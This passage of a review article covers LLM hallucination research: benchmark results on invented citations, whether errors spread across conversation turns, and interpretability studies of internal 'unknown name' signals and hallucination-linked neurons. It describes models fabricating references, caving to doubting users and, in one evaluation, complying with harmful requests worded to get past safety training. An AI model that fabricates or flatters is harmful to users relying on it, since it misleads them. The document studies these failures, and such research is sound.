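Larger and newer models generally did better. Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, the lowest of any configuration. But GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases and Opus 4.5's rate in programming rose slightly with search, by amounts small enough to be chance.

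These figures don't estimate how often a chatbot misleads an ordinary user. The benchmark is deliberately difficult, and it requires detailed citations, which give a model many chances to fail. The average also combines rates measured per claim with rates measured per whole reply. The models date from the second half of 2025. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5 and Anthropic has released Claude Opus 4.8, so the ranking is of little use for comparing the best models now.

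Randomness in choosing tokens hardly affected the hallucination rate. Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0% at the lowest setting and 59.6% at a much higher one, and GLM-4.7, an open model, stayed between 77.1% and 77.5% at three settings. More randomness had clearly raised GPT-2's rate in the experiment by Das and colleagues. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but random token selection looks like a much weaker cause in these newer models.

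### Wrong references and misused ones

A model that cites a nonexistent paper makes a different mistake from one that cites a real paper for a claim the paper does not contain. A reader can catch the first mistake by searching for the title, but has to open the paper and find the passage to catch the second.

The developers reported the two failures separately for research questions. A wrong reference always counts as a hallucination, so subtracting the rate of wrong references from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source but lack adequate support.

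| Model | All hallucinated claims | Wrong reference | Real reference, claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| with web search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| with web search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Search removed most of the wrong references from both models' answers. For GPT-5.2, this accounts for almost all of the improvement, because the share of claims citing a real source that didn't support them barely changed. A user who only checked that the links worked would have thought GPT-5.2 much more reliable than it was.

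Opus 4.5 also halved the share of misused sources. The developers noticed that Claude cited encyclopaedic pages far more often, while GPT more often found research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. GPT-5.2 may therefore often have described papers it had not read in full. If so, the gap between the two models reflects their choice of sources and their tools as much as their tendency to invent claims.

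In programming, models similarly made up function calls more often than the names of packages to import or install. The benchmark's developers suggest that names and titles appear repeatedly across the web, whereas the details of how a function behaves, or what a paper found, may appear only in the full documentation or the paper itself. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about rare facts, although nobody has counted how often the details in HalluHard occur in the models' training data.

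### More reasoning, and things that do not exist

Reasoning before answering helped some models a great deal. On legal cases, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims with reasoning switched off and 28.8% with a little reasoning. The rate rose to 33.5% at the medium setting and fell to 25.7% at the high one. For Opus 4.5, the rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one.

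The developers point out that models wrote longer and more detailed replies when they reasoned more, which creates more opportunities for error. Opus 4.5 cited 734 different sources at the low reasoning setting and 1,073 at the high one. Length alone can't explain the result, because the hallucination rate is a share of claims, and a longer reply makes more claims. The extra claims would also have to be more likely to be wrong than the rest, which could happen if a model states what it knows best first and then moves on to finer detail.

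In a separate experiment, the developers used 350 short questions to test whether models struggle more with obscure things or with things that do not exist. Some questions were about real but little-known items, such as the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a work by the artist Abir Karmakar, or papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others were about invented items, such as the elevation of "Mount Everbriar". Models tended to abstain when the item was invented and to hallucinate when it was real but obscure. Wording could not explain this difference for art and research, where the developers used the same question templates for real and invented items.

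Their explanation is that the training data contains nothing about an invented name but just enough about an obscure one to give a guess some chance of being right, so the incentive to guess leads models to answer when the name is obscure. This is plausible but untested, since the experiment did not measure what the training data contained.

The result also suggests that models are not gullible about every false premise. They often declined to accept the one in a question about the height of Mount Everbriar, but the nonsense questions in BullshitBench fooled GPT-5.5 more than half the time. One possible reason is that the tabs, the spaces and the customers all exist and only the connection between them is false, so the question contains no unfamiliar name to signal the problem.

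### What happened from turn to turn

In the three subjects that involve citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. The developers attribute this to models conditioning on their own earlier mistakes, and cite Sinha and colleagues. As evidence, they counted how many of the wrong references in the first reply to the research questions reappeared in later replies.

| Model | Wrong references in first turn | Repeated later | Share |
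|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 223 | 21 | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 152 | 19 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 4% |

Between about 3% and 20% of each model's wrong references reappeared, and across all seven models 137 of 1,860 did (about 7%). This seems to be weak support for the claim. Opus 4.5 produced 256 wrong references in the first turn and made only ten repeats over the next two, so exact repetition could have added little to its later rates.

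Repeated errors don't establish that a model is conditioning on its earlier mistakes either. A model that gets a reference wrong because of its training might produce the same wrong reference in a fresh conversation. It would also help to know how often correct references reappeared. If a fifth of GPT-5.2's correct references also did, the model would have been returning to sources it had already cited, which is normal in a conversation on one topic.

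On the other hand, the count could understate the problem. Suppose a model invents a study showing that a drug is safe in pregnancy, and two turns later recommends a dose for pregnant patients with a different citation. The first error may well have led to the second, but the count would miss this because the model did not repeat the reference.

Programming fits the theory poorly, because hallucination rates there fell over the three turns. The developers' explanation is that conversations begin with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function or handling one special case, which leaves less room for invention. This makes sense, and shorter code also has fewer places for an error, which matters because a single error flags the whole reply.

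But a change in the questions could explain a rise in errors as well as a fall. In the legal conversations, the simulated user had instructions to ask specific follow-up questions focused on precedents, cases or principles. A first question about eviction might lead to a third about how one appeal court has treated one exception. A model could do worse on that third question even if it had made no earlier errors. The questions also differ between models, because each follow-up depends on what the model said before.

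The simulated user can pass on a model's error because its questions draw on the conversation so far. If the model has cited an invented case, the next question may be about how later courts applied that case. The question then contains a false premise that the model introduced. Any errors that follow result from the first one, but they may come more from accepting the user's premise than from relying on the model's own earlier reply.

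A test of tool-using assistants has the same difficulty. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on using online tools to answer an incomplete first request, such as asking when the "big game" is, and then two follow-ups from a simulated user. The best model resolved 69.6% of requests but only 39.8% of whole conversations. If requests had succeeded independently at that rate, it would have resolved about 34% of conversations, so its failures were slightly clustered within conversations. One failure may have led to the next, or some sets of tools may have been harder to use.

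Every model also did worse on both follow-ups than on the first request. The scoring could explain part of this, since the judge sees only each request's section of the conversation and might mark down a reply that correctly relied on an earlier result. Gholami and colleagues measured whether the user got what they needed, and a model can fail at that without saying anything false.

### How to test whether errors spread

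To find out whether an early error causes later ones, a researcher would have to ask the same model the same later question after two versions of the conversation history, one with the error and one without. Comparing conversations that happened to start well with ones that started badly would not be enough, because a model that gets its first answer wrong probably knows little about the subject and would be more likely to get the third wrong whatever its history contained.

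A test could start from HalluHard conversations in which the first reply contains a wrong claim. An expert would replace that claim with a correct one of similar length and tone and change nothing else. The follow-up question should not mention the claim, or the test would mix the model's own error with a false premise from the user. The model would then answer the follow-up many times in both the original and the corrected conversation, and the judge would count new hallucinations separately from repeats of the original error. In a third condition, the model would answer a standalone version of the follow-up in a new conversation, which would show how hard the question is by itself.

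Suppose that models hallucinate in 40% of claims in the first turn and 60% in the third. Suppose also that the rate for the third question is 50% when it is asked alone, 52% after a conversation history with the earlier error corrected, and 60% after the original history. Then 10 of the 20 extra percentage points come from harder questions, 2 from having a conversation at all, and 8 from the error. If the rate were also 60% after the corrected history, the error would have made no difference.

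The same set-up could compare the three routes. Moving the false claim from the assistant's reply to the user's message would show whether models defer more to users or to themselves. Adding irrelevant turns between the claim and the question, as Ye and colleagues did after fixing the correct answers, would show how much models lose track as the conversation grows. Sinha and colleagues have already made the central comparison for sums. It could also be made for citations, but experts would have to write a correct replacement for each false claim.

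The cause of the rise in errors affects what developers should do. If most of the rise comes from the early error, having the model recheck its earlier citations before building on them could prevent much of it. If most of it comes from harder questions, rechecking would help little, and the model would do better to search again and read the sources for the new question.

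## Whether a model registers that it lacks knowledge

In HalluHard, models often declined to answer questions about invented things but made up details about real, obscure ones. Researchers disagree about what differs inside the model between the two cases. On one view, a model has an internal signal that it lacks the facts, and it hallucinates when this signal is too weak or has too little influence on the reply. If so, reading or strengthening the signal could prevent many errors. Critics answer that the signal shows only whether the model is drawing on something it has learned. A confident error also draws on learned material, so it looks much the same inside the model as a correct answer.

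Testing either view requires access to a model's internal activity, so most of the evidence comes from open models much smaller than the leading assistants.

### Sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, often a few thousand long. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because most help represent many unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are patterns across the whole list. A direction usually involves many neurons, so finding one does not show that a few particular neurons drive a behaviour.

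A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection. It works in two steps:

a = f(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a W_dec + b_dec

Here x is the model's list, and a is a much longer list whose entries researchers call latents. The function f sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. Each remaining entry multiplies its own row of W_dec, which is that latent's direction, and the sum x̂ should come close to x. Training adjusts the weights (W), the offsets (b) and the thresholds to minimise

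‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in a)

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, and the second penalises using many latents at once. For example, the list for "James" in "LeBron James" might become 5 times a basketball direction plus 3 times a surname direction, with thousands of other latents at zero.

Researchers name each of the autoencoder's latents by looking at the texts on which it is active, so the name is an interpretation. They can test it by adding a multiple of the latent's direction to x while the model runs, which is called steering, and checking whether the output changes as they would expect from the name.

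### Directions for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method to look for a signal that a model lacks knowledge. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on facts about them. They called an item known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

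They then ran autoencoders on the last token of each name. Each latent's score was the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown ones, or the reverse for latents that detect unknown names. For example, a latent active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They ranked latents by their lowest score across the four types of item, which ruled out any that worked for only one type, such as films.

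The best latents were in the middle layers and worked for all four types. One was active on "LeBron James" and *12 Angry Men*, and another was active on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented film *20 Angry Men*.

To find out whether these directions affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of the smaller Gemma model on 100 questions about unknown items. The model normally declined some of these questions, but it declined almost all of them when the researchers added the unknown-name direction. It also declined a question about a well-known basketball player with that direction added. Removing the direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss.

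These results are good evidence that the directions help cause refusals. It is less clear how much they matter at ordinary strength, because the experiments added them at about twice the overall size of the model's own activations at that point. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoders had been trained on the base model, so post-training seems to have reused a distinction already present in that model.

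The directions seem to work partly by affecting attention heads, the parts of a model that copy information from one token to another. When Gemma recalls a fact, early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads copy the relevant attribute, such as a player's birthplace, to the position where the answer begins. These later heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-name direction reduced their attention to names, even known ones, and steering with the known-name direction increased it. An unknown name therefore seems both to encourage the model to refuse and to suppress its recall of attributes.

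The model made poor use of this signal when the researchers asked it directly whether it was sure it knew a name. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only a little.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for latents that could predict a wrong answer before the model gave it. The best one reached an AUROC of 0.73, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct answer 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Errors were evidently harder to recognise than unfamiliar names.

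### Claude's default refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million features, similar to an autoencoder's latents, replace many of the neurons. They then traced which features activate or suppress others, and tested these findings by changing features in the original model.

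In the main example, a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is unfamiliar to the model. When the model only had to continue a sentence about Batkin, without the chat format, it wrote that he plays pickleball. As an assistant, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

The refusal starts with features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant. These activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default, which Anthropic called counter-intuitive. The unfamiliar name further strengthens the "can't answer" features. The word "sport" activates features that push the model to name a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them.

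When the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, features related to Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues then activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical".

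The same mechanism may explain a natural hallucination. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study. Several "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough produced a refusal. The model apparently answered because the name was familiar, although it lacked the requested fact.

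The explanation is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from those successful cases.

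### When the signal does not stop the answer

A model can also have a clear internal signal that it lacks knowledge and still answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models called Bielik on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 names of each kind in each field. Two simple measures of how concentrated a model's internal activity was, taken before it wrote a word, separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. They separated famous names from obscure real ones just as well, so the oddness of invented names does not explain the result.

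Yet in 2,520 answers about athletes, the models declined only twice and hedged once. This supports the view that models often hallucinate because they fail to act on an available signal. It also suggests that developers have to train a model to use the signal, since the assistants that Ferrando and Lindsey studied had been trained to decline some questions.

But the signal was a poor guide to whether an answer would be right. It was already near its maximum in the smallest model, which got none of the 42 famous athletes fully right under strict grading, while the largest model got 19 right. Among famous athletes, attempts to distinguish correct answers from errors gave inconsistent results. The best probe reached 0.93 on the largest model, a result Brzezinka calls suggestive rather than established.

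Newer commercial models can also treat an unfamiliar name as familiar. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14% to 20% of made-up names. That test examined only the models' answers, so it cannot show whether the internal signal was wrong or was correct but did not affect the answers.

### Errors that look like recall

The critics' best example is the false statement that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Obama was born in Honolulu but built a career in Chicago, so training text strongly links him to that city. A model that makes this mistake has information about Obama, but a real association leads it to the wrong answer.

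In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested how common such errors are and whether they can be detected. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, because it depended on what the model had learned about the subject. Otherwise they called it unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

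Probes separated unassociated errors from Llama's correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but for associated errors the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.69. The probability of the answer's tokens did no better than chance on associated errors, with an AUROC of 0.49.

This result follows partly from the labels, since the researchers defined associated errors as those that depend on the subject's name as strongly as correct answers do. They acknowledge this for the measures based on attention. But associated errors also resembled correct answers in ways the labelling did not use, such as the model's internal activity at the last token. An AUROC of 0.69 means that some difference remains.

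Cheang and colleagues then tried to train Llama to decline questions. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of questions that it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of questions that had led to associated errors.

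Associated errors were also most common on the subjects users are likely to ask about. They made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page visits, and 1% of answers about the least popular.

### Ignorance and errors despite knowledge

A model can also give a wrong answer to a question that it usually gets right. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated such errors from ignorance by asking three small open models each question six times. They counted a question as known if the model answered it correctly every time and as unknown if it never did, and set aside the rest. They then changed the prompt and asked the known questions again.

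Even when the new prompt only asked for factual and precise answers, the models got 4% to 12% of these questions wrong. For example, Mistral had placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean but now placed it in the Pacific. When the prompt began with three other questions answered falsely, the error rate rose to between 11% and 24%. These false answers resemble earlier mistakes in a conversation, but they may also have led the models to treat wrong answers as part of the task.

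Separating errors made despite knowledge from errors due to ignorance helps predict which remedies work. An added instruction to be accurate despite any problems in the text corrected 9% to 51% of the errors made despite knowledge, depending on the model, questions and prompt, but at most 3.2% of those due to ignorance. A probe of the models' internal activity sorted answers into correct answers and the two kinds of error with about 50% to 70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The activity therefore differed somewhat between the three groups, but not enough for a reliable detector.

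A model can also be confident when it gives a wrong answer despite knowing the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token and whether repeated answers agreed in meaning. Between 10% and 40% of hallucinations still scored above the certainty threshold that best separated them from correct answers. Post-trained models did worse than their base models. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the chat version's errors had one of at least 0.9.

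The same questions tended to produce these confident errors under two quite different prompts, so chance does not explain them. For Mistral on one set of trivia questions, the confident errors from the two prompts overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for random selections of its errors. But all three measures of certainty come from the model's outputs, so the study does not rule out a warning signal elsewhere in the model.

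### What probes for truth detect

Some researchers have looked for such a signal by training probes to recognise correct answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that these probes work best on the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". On trivia questions, a probe on the answer reached an AUROC of 0.85 for the chat version of Mistral 7B, compared with 0.71 for a probe at the end of the reply and 0.75 for the best method based on output probabilities.

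They also had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to select one of the answers. For some groups of questions on which the model had no clear preference for the right answer, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. This is some of the best evidence that a model can contain useful information about whether an answer is correct without using it when it answers.

In the same study, Orgad and colleagues found that such probes rarely did better than output probabilities when tested on a different dataset from the one used in training. The probes transferred best between tasks that required similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions, so there may be no single internal marker of truth. A model's internal activity also seems to reveal indecision much better than consistent mistakes. The probes' AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that produced more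 than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for cases where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

Changes in wording can weaken the signal too. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, negation, unusual word order and translation into French and Spanish. Probes of Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form, but scores fell as the text became less like ordinary training text. The researchers trained new probes on the altered statements, so the drop was not just a failure of the original probes to transfer. Scores also fell on questions the model could answer correctly, so a weak truth signal does not always indicate missing knowledge.

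Probes have done better at finding invented details in long answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag unsupported names, dates and citations as a model writes. On Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe scored 0.87 and one that also made small adjustments to the model scored 0.90, while a method that compares the meanings of repeated answers scored 0.71.

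Claude, using web search, labeled the data for this test. It agreed with a human checker on 84% of 50 items, so some labels were wrong. The probes also detected hallucinations in text written by other models. This makes them more useful, but it suggests that they respond partly to signs in the text and not only to gaps in the knowledge of the model running them.

These results are compatible with those of Cheang and colleagues, because a probe can score well overall and still miss many associated errors, like the Obama one. About 84% of the errors in their Llama data were unassociated, so a single probe that scored 0.93 on those and 0.69 on the associated errors would score 0.89 overall. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting the two scores separately.

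### Which errors familiarity could explain

A familiarity signal could best explain invented facts about people, places and works that a model has barely encountered. If the signal is clear but the model answers anyway, as Bielik did, training it to decline should help. The signal could also explain some errors about half-familiar names. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not name a paper he had written. The same may happen with the obscure artworks and papers in HalluHard, but nobody seems to have measured these signals on its questions.

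The signal is much less useful when every name is familiar. It cannot show that Obama's link to Chicago is the wrong one to use when answering a question about his birthplace. It also would not detect nonsense questions about familiar things, like those in BullshitBench.

It also doesn't cover most faithfulness errors, such as the contradictory replies about the 101 bus. To avoid contradicting itself, a model has to compare its new statement with the earlier one. A probe might detect the contradiction, but it would have to track whether the statement agrees with the conversation rather than whether a name is familiar.

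### Internal signals over a conversation

Most of these studies examined single questions or single replies. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026), which tracks a model's internal activity across turns of reasoning, notes that the hallucination detector most similar to its own method analyses each response in isolation.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a factuality direction keeps its meaning as a conversation develops. They found the direction in Gemma 3 27B using yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and made sure it still worked when a user had told the model to give opposite answers. They then replayed conversations in which an assistant takes on an unusual role, including one where it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself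 a god.

The direction stayed fairly stable for general facts but reversed for questions related to the conversation, so that false answers to those questions scored as more factual than true ones. The model's accuracy also fell from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. A detector based on this direction would therefore have classified the false answers as factual just when the model had started to give them.

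The effect was much smaller after the model had written a clearly fictional story, and a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversal as role-play rather than a change in what the model has learned. They tested only a few conversations, most of them dramatic, so ordinary requests about travel or contracts may not have the same effect.

No published study appears to have tracked the known-name and unknown-name latents over a conversation. A researcher could ask Gemma where Wilson Brown was born, then ask again after ten turns in which the user discusses Brown's team and injuries. Those turns would make the name familiar without supplying a birthplace. If the unknown-name latent then stopped activating and the model invented an answer, repetition might have disabled the signal. Repeating the test with ten turns about a different invented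 player would show whether conversation length alone had the same effect.

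## Whether hallucination can be traced to particular neurons

Gemma's unknown-name signal is a direction, which usually involves many neurons. Some researchers have instead looked for a small set of individual neurons whose activity rises when a model hallucinates. If such neurons also cause the errors, developers could monitor them or reduce their activity.

Each layer of a language model includes a feedforward network with thousands of neurons. For every token, each neuron computes one number, its activation, and multiplies its own fixed list of output weights by that number. The network's output is the sum of the results. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, has 34 layers with 10,240 neurons each, or 348,160 in total. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than one in a thousand neurons are enough to predict whether an answer is a hallucination, and that the same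 neurons make a model comply too readily.

### Choosing the neurons

Gao and colleagues asked six open models general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, ten times each. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time without declining. This excluded errors caused only by random token selection. They then used GPT-4o to mark the words in each reply that stated the answer, so that filler such as "The answer is" would not affect the measurements.

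For each token, they measured how much each neuron contributed to the output of its layer's feedforward network:

contribution of neuron j = ‖h_j‖ / ‖h‖

Here h is the network's full output vector, and h_j is what that vector would be if every other neuron were set to zero. The bars denote a vector's magnitude. If h_j has magnitude 0.3 and h has magnitude 10, the contribution is 0.03. The ratio is the same for an activation of 2 as for one of −2, although these push the output in opposite directions. A high ratio also doesn't guarantee that the neuron affects the answer, because later layers may cancel what it adds.

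They averaged each neuron's contribution over the answer's tokens and, separately, over the rest of the reply. These averages were the inputs x to a classifier:

probability of hallucination = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_D x_D)

The function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, D is the number of neurons, and each θ is a weight. Training minimises the classifier's prediction error plus a penalty, λ × (|θ₁| + … + |θ_D|). This L1 penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. The classifier had to distinguish the answer tokens in wrong replies from the answer tokens in correct replies and from the non-answer tokens in both. This discourages it from choosing neurons that are active for any factual claim, or for text in general. (The paper's printed formula swaps the labels for correct and wrong replies, but the intended rule is clear from the text.) The neurons with positive weights are the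 H-Neurons, and Gemma 3 4B has about 35 of them.

This procedure takes its right and wrong answers from different questions, and the questions a model always gets wrong are probably about more obscure subjects. A neuron that responds to obscure names could therefore get a positive weight even if it plays no part in producing errors. Gao and colleagues also set the strength of the penalty partly by how well the model still answered TriviaQA questions with the chosen neurons switched off, which favours neurons that the model can do without on those questions.

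### How well the neurons detect errors

Gao and colleagues tested the classifiers on new TriviaQA questions, on real web searches (NQ-Open), on biomedical questions (BioASQ) and on questions about invented things, such as who makes a medicine that does not exist. They kept equal numbers of hallucinated and faithful replies, so random guessing would be right half the time. For comparison, they trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

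| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
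| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

*Accuracy (%) with H-Neurons, and with random neurons in brackets.*

The H-Neurons clearly carry information about errors, even on biomedical questions that were not in the classifiers' training data. Gao and colleagues write that the H-Neurons outperform random neurons in every setting. But on questions about invented things, the classifier using Llama 3.1 8B's H-Neurons scored 43.1%, below both the score with random neurons and the 50% expected from guessing.

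The random neurons also did better than guessing in almost every case, which suggests that information about errors is spread widely through the network. A stricter comparison would be to remove the H-Neurons and refit the classifier on the rest. If accuracy barely fell, the H-Neurons would be only one of many sets of neurons that can be used to detect errors.

### Turning the neurons up and down

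To test whether the neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model ran. A factor of 0 switches them off, 1 leaves them alone and 3 triples them. They then measured how often the models gave in to four kinds of pressure:

- a question with a false premise, such as one about the feathers of cats
- a supplied text with false information, for instance about Marie Curie
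- a user who answers a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- a request for harmful help, worded to get around safety training

Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If the slopes are in percentage points per unit of the factor, as the charts suggest, going from 0 to 3 raised compliance by about nine points in the smaller models and seven in the larger ones. The rise was not always steady. As the factor increased, Gemma 3 4B gave in to doubting users more often at first and then less often.

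Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request even when the response is false or unsafe. On this account, a model that invents an answer gives the user the answer they seem to expect instead of admitting ignorance. This would connect hallucination with flattery and failures to refuse harmful requests.

The results on invented things give this reading some support. A faithful reply to a question about a nonexistent medicine has to avoid answering it, so the classifier was separating replies that complied from those that did not. In five of the six models, it did this better with neurons chosen for a different task than with random ones.

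But researchers found these neurons by comparing correct answers with wrong ones, and the training data left out refusals, so every reply complied with the user's request. Over-compliance alone therefore doesn't explain why the neurons contribute more to wrong answers. Perhaps a model needs a stronger push to answer when it lacks a fact, much as Claude's "known answer" features have to overcome its default refusal. Researchers could test this by measuring how much the neurons contribute to correct answers with and without pressure to answer.

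Compliance may also have risen simply because the intervention damaged the models. Tripling the activations of any set of neurons could do this, and a damaged model might accept more false premises or abandon more correct answers. Gao and colleagues compared H-Neurons with random neurons for detection but describe no such comparison for the interventions. The comparison between small and large models has a similar weakness, because the share of neurons scaled was 35 times larger in Mistral 7B than in Mistral Small.

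The test with false texts is also an odd measure of hallucination. The prompt supplies invented information and asks the model to answer from it, so a reply that follows the text is faithful to its source. A developer who suppressed these neurons to reduce factuality errors could cause more faithfulness errors in a chatbot that answers from documents.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing the neurons by simply scaling them gives too little control, and that developers would have to reduce hallucinations without making the model less helpful.

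### Whether the neurons come from pretraining

The link between H-Neurons and wrong answers appears to exist before post-training, the stage that teaches a model to be an obliging assistant and where over-compliance might be expected to start. Gao and colleagues took the classifiers they had trained on the finished assistants and applied them to the six base models. The classifiers still ranked wrong answers above correct ones much more often than chance, with an AUROC above 0.86 on TriviaQA for both Mistral models.

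Gao and colleagues also compared the neurons' weights before and after post-training and ranked all neurons from 0 (most changed) to 1 (least changed). A random set of neurons would average about 0.5. The H-Neurons in Mistral Small averaged 0.97, so post-training changed them less than it changed most other neurons. For the Gemma and Llama models, they report averages above 0.58. The difference from 0.5 is statistically significant, but the H-Neurons in these models could be only slightly more stable than the typical neuron.

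This is good evidence that the predictive signal exists before post-training, and Gao and colleagues connect this finding to Kalai and colleagues' theory that pretraining produces errors. It is weaker evidence about over-compliance, because Gao and colleagues describe no scaling experiments on base models. A signal that a subject is obscure would also appear in pretraining and remain largely unchanged through post-training. Post-training could then connect that signal to new behaviour, as it seems to have done with Gemma's unknown-name direction.

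### A replication that chose different neurons

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They searched separately using 2,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. Although they counted every neuron with a non-zero weight, not just the positively weighted ones that Gao and colleagues counted, they found no more than ten in each search.

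Cavus and colleagues replicated the detection result. Their Gemma classifier trained on TriviaQA had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on wrong answers) of 71% on TriviaQA, 78% on BioASQ and 65% on NQ-Open. The original figures for the same model were 77%, 71% and 71%. They say that they exceeded the original results on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they compare a gap in AUROC with a gap in accuracy, which is a different quantity. They also graded refusals as wrong when they built their training data, so their classifiers may have learned partly to recognise refusals.

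The choice of neurons was much less stable. Cavus and colleagues checked it on Gemma in several ways.

| Check | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen neurons that correlate above 0.7 with an unchosen one | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Overlap between searches on resampled data | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Chosen neurons that also rank at the top under an L2 penalty | 10% | 25% | 0% |

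The overlap is the number of neurons that both searches find, divided by the number that at least one finds. At an overlap of 0.47, two sets of ten share between six and seven neurons. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights instead of their absolute values.

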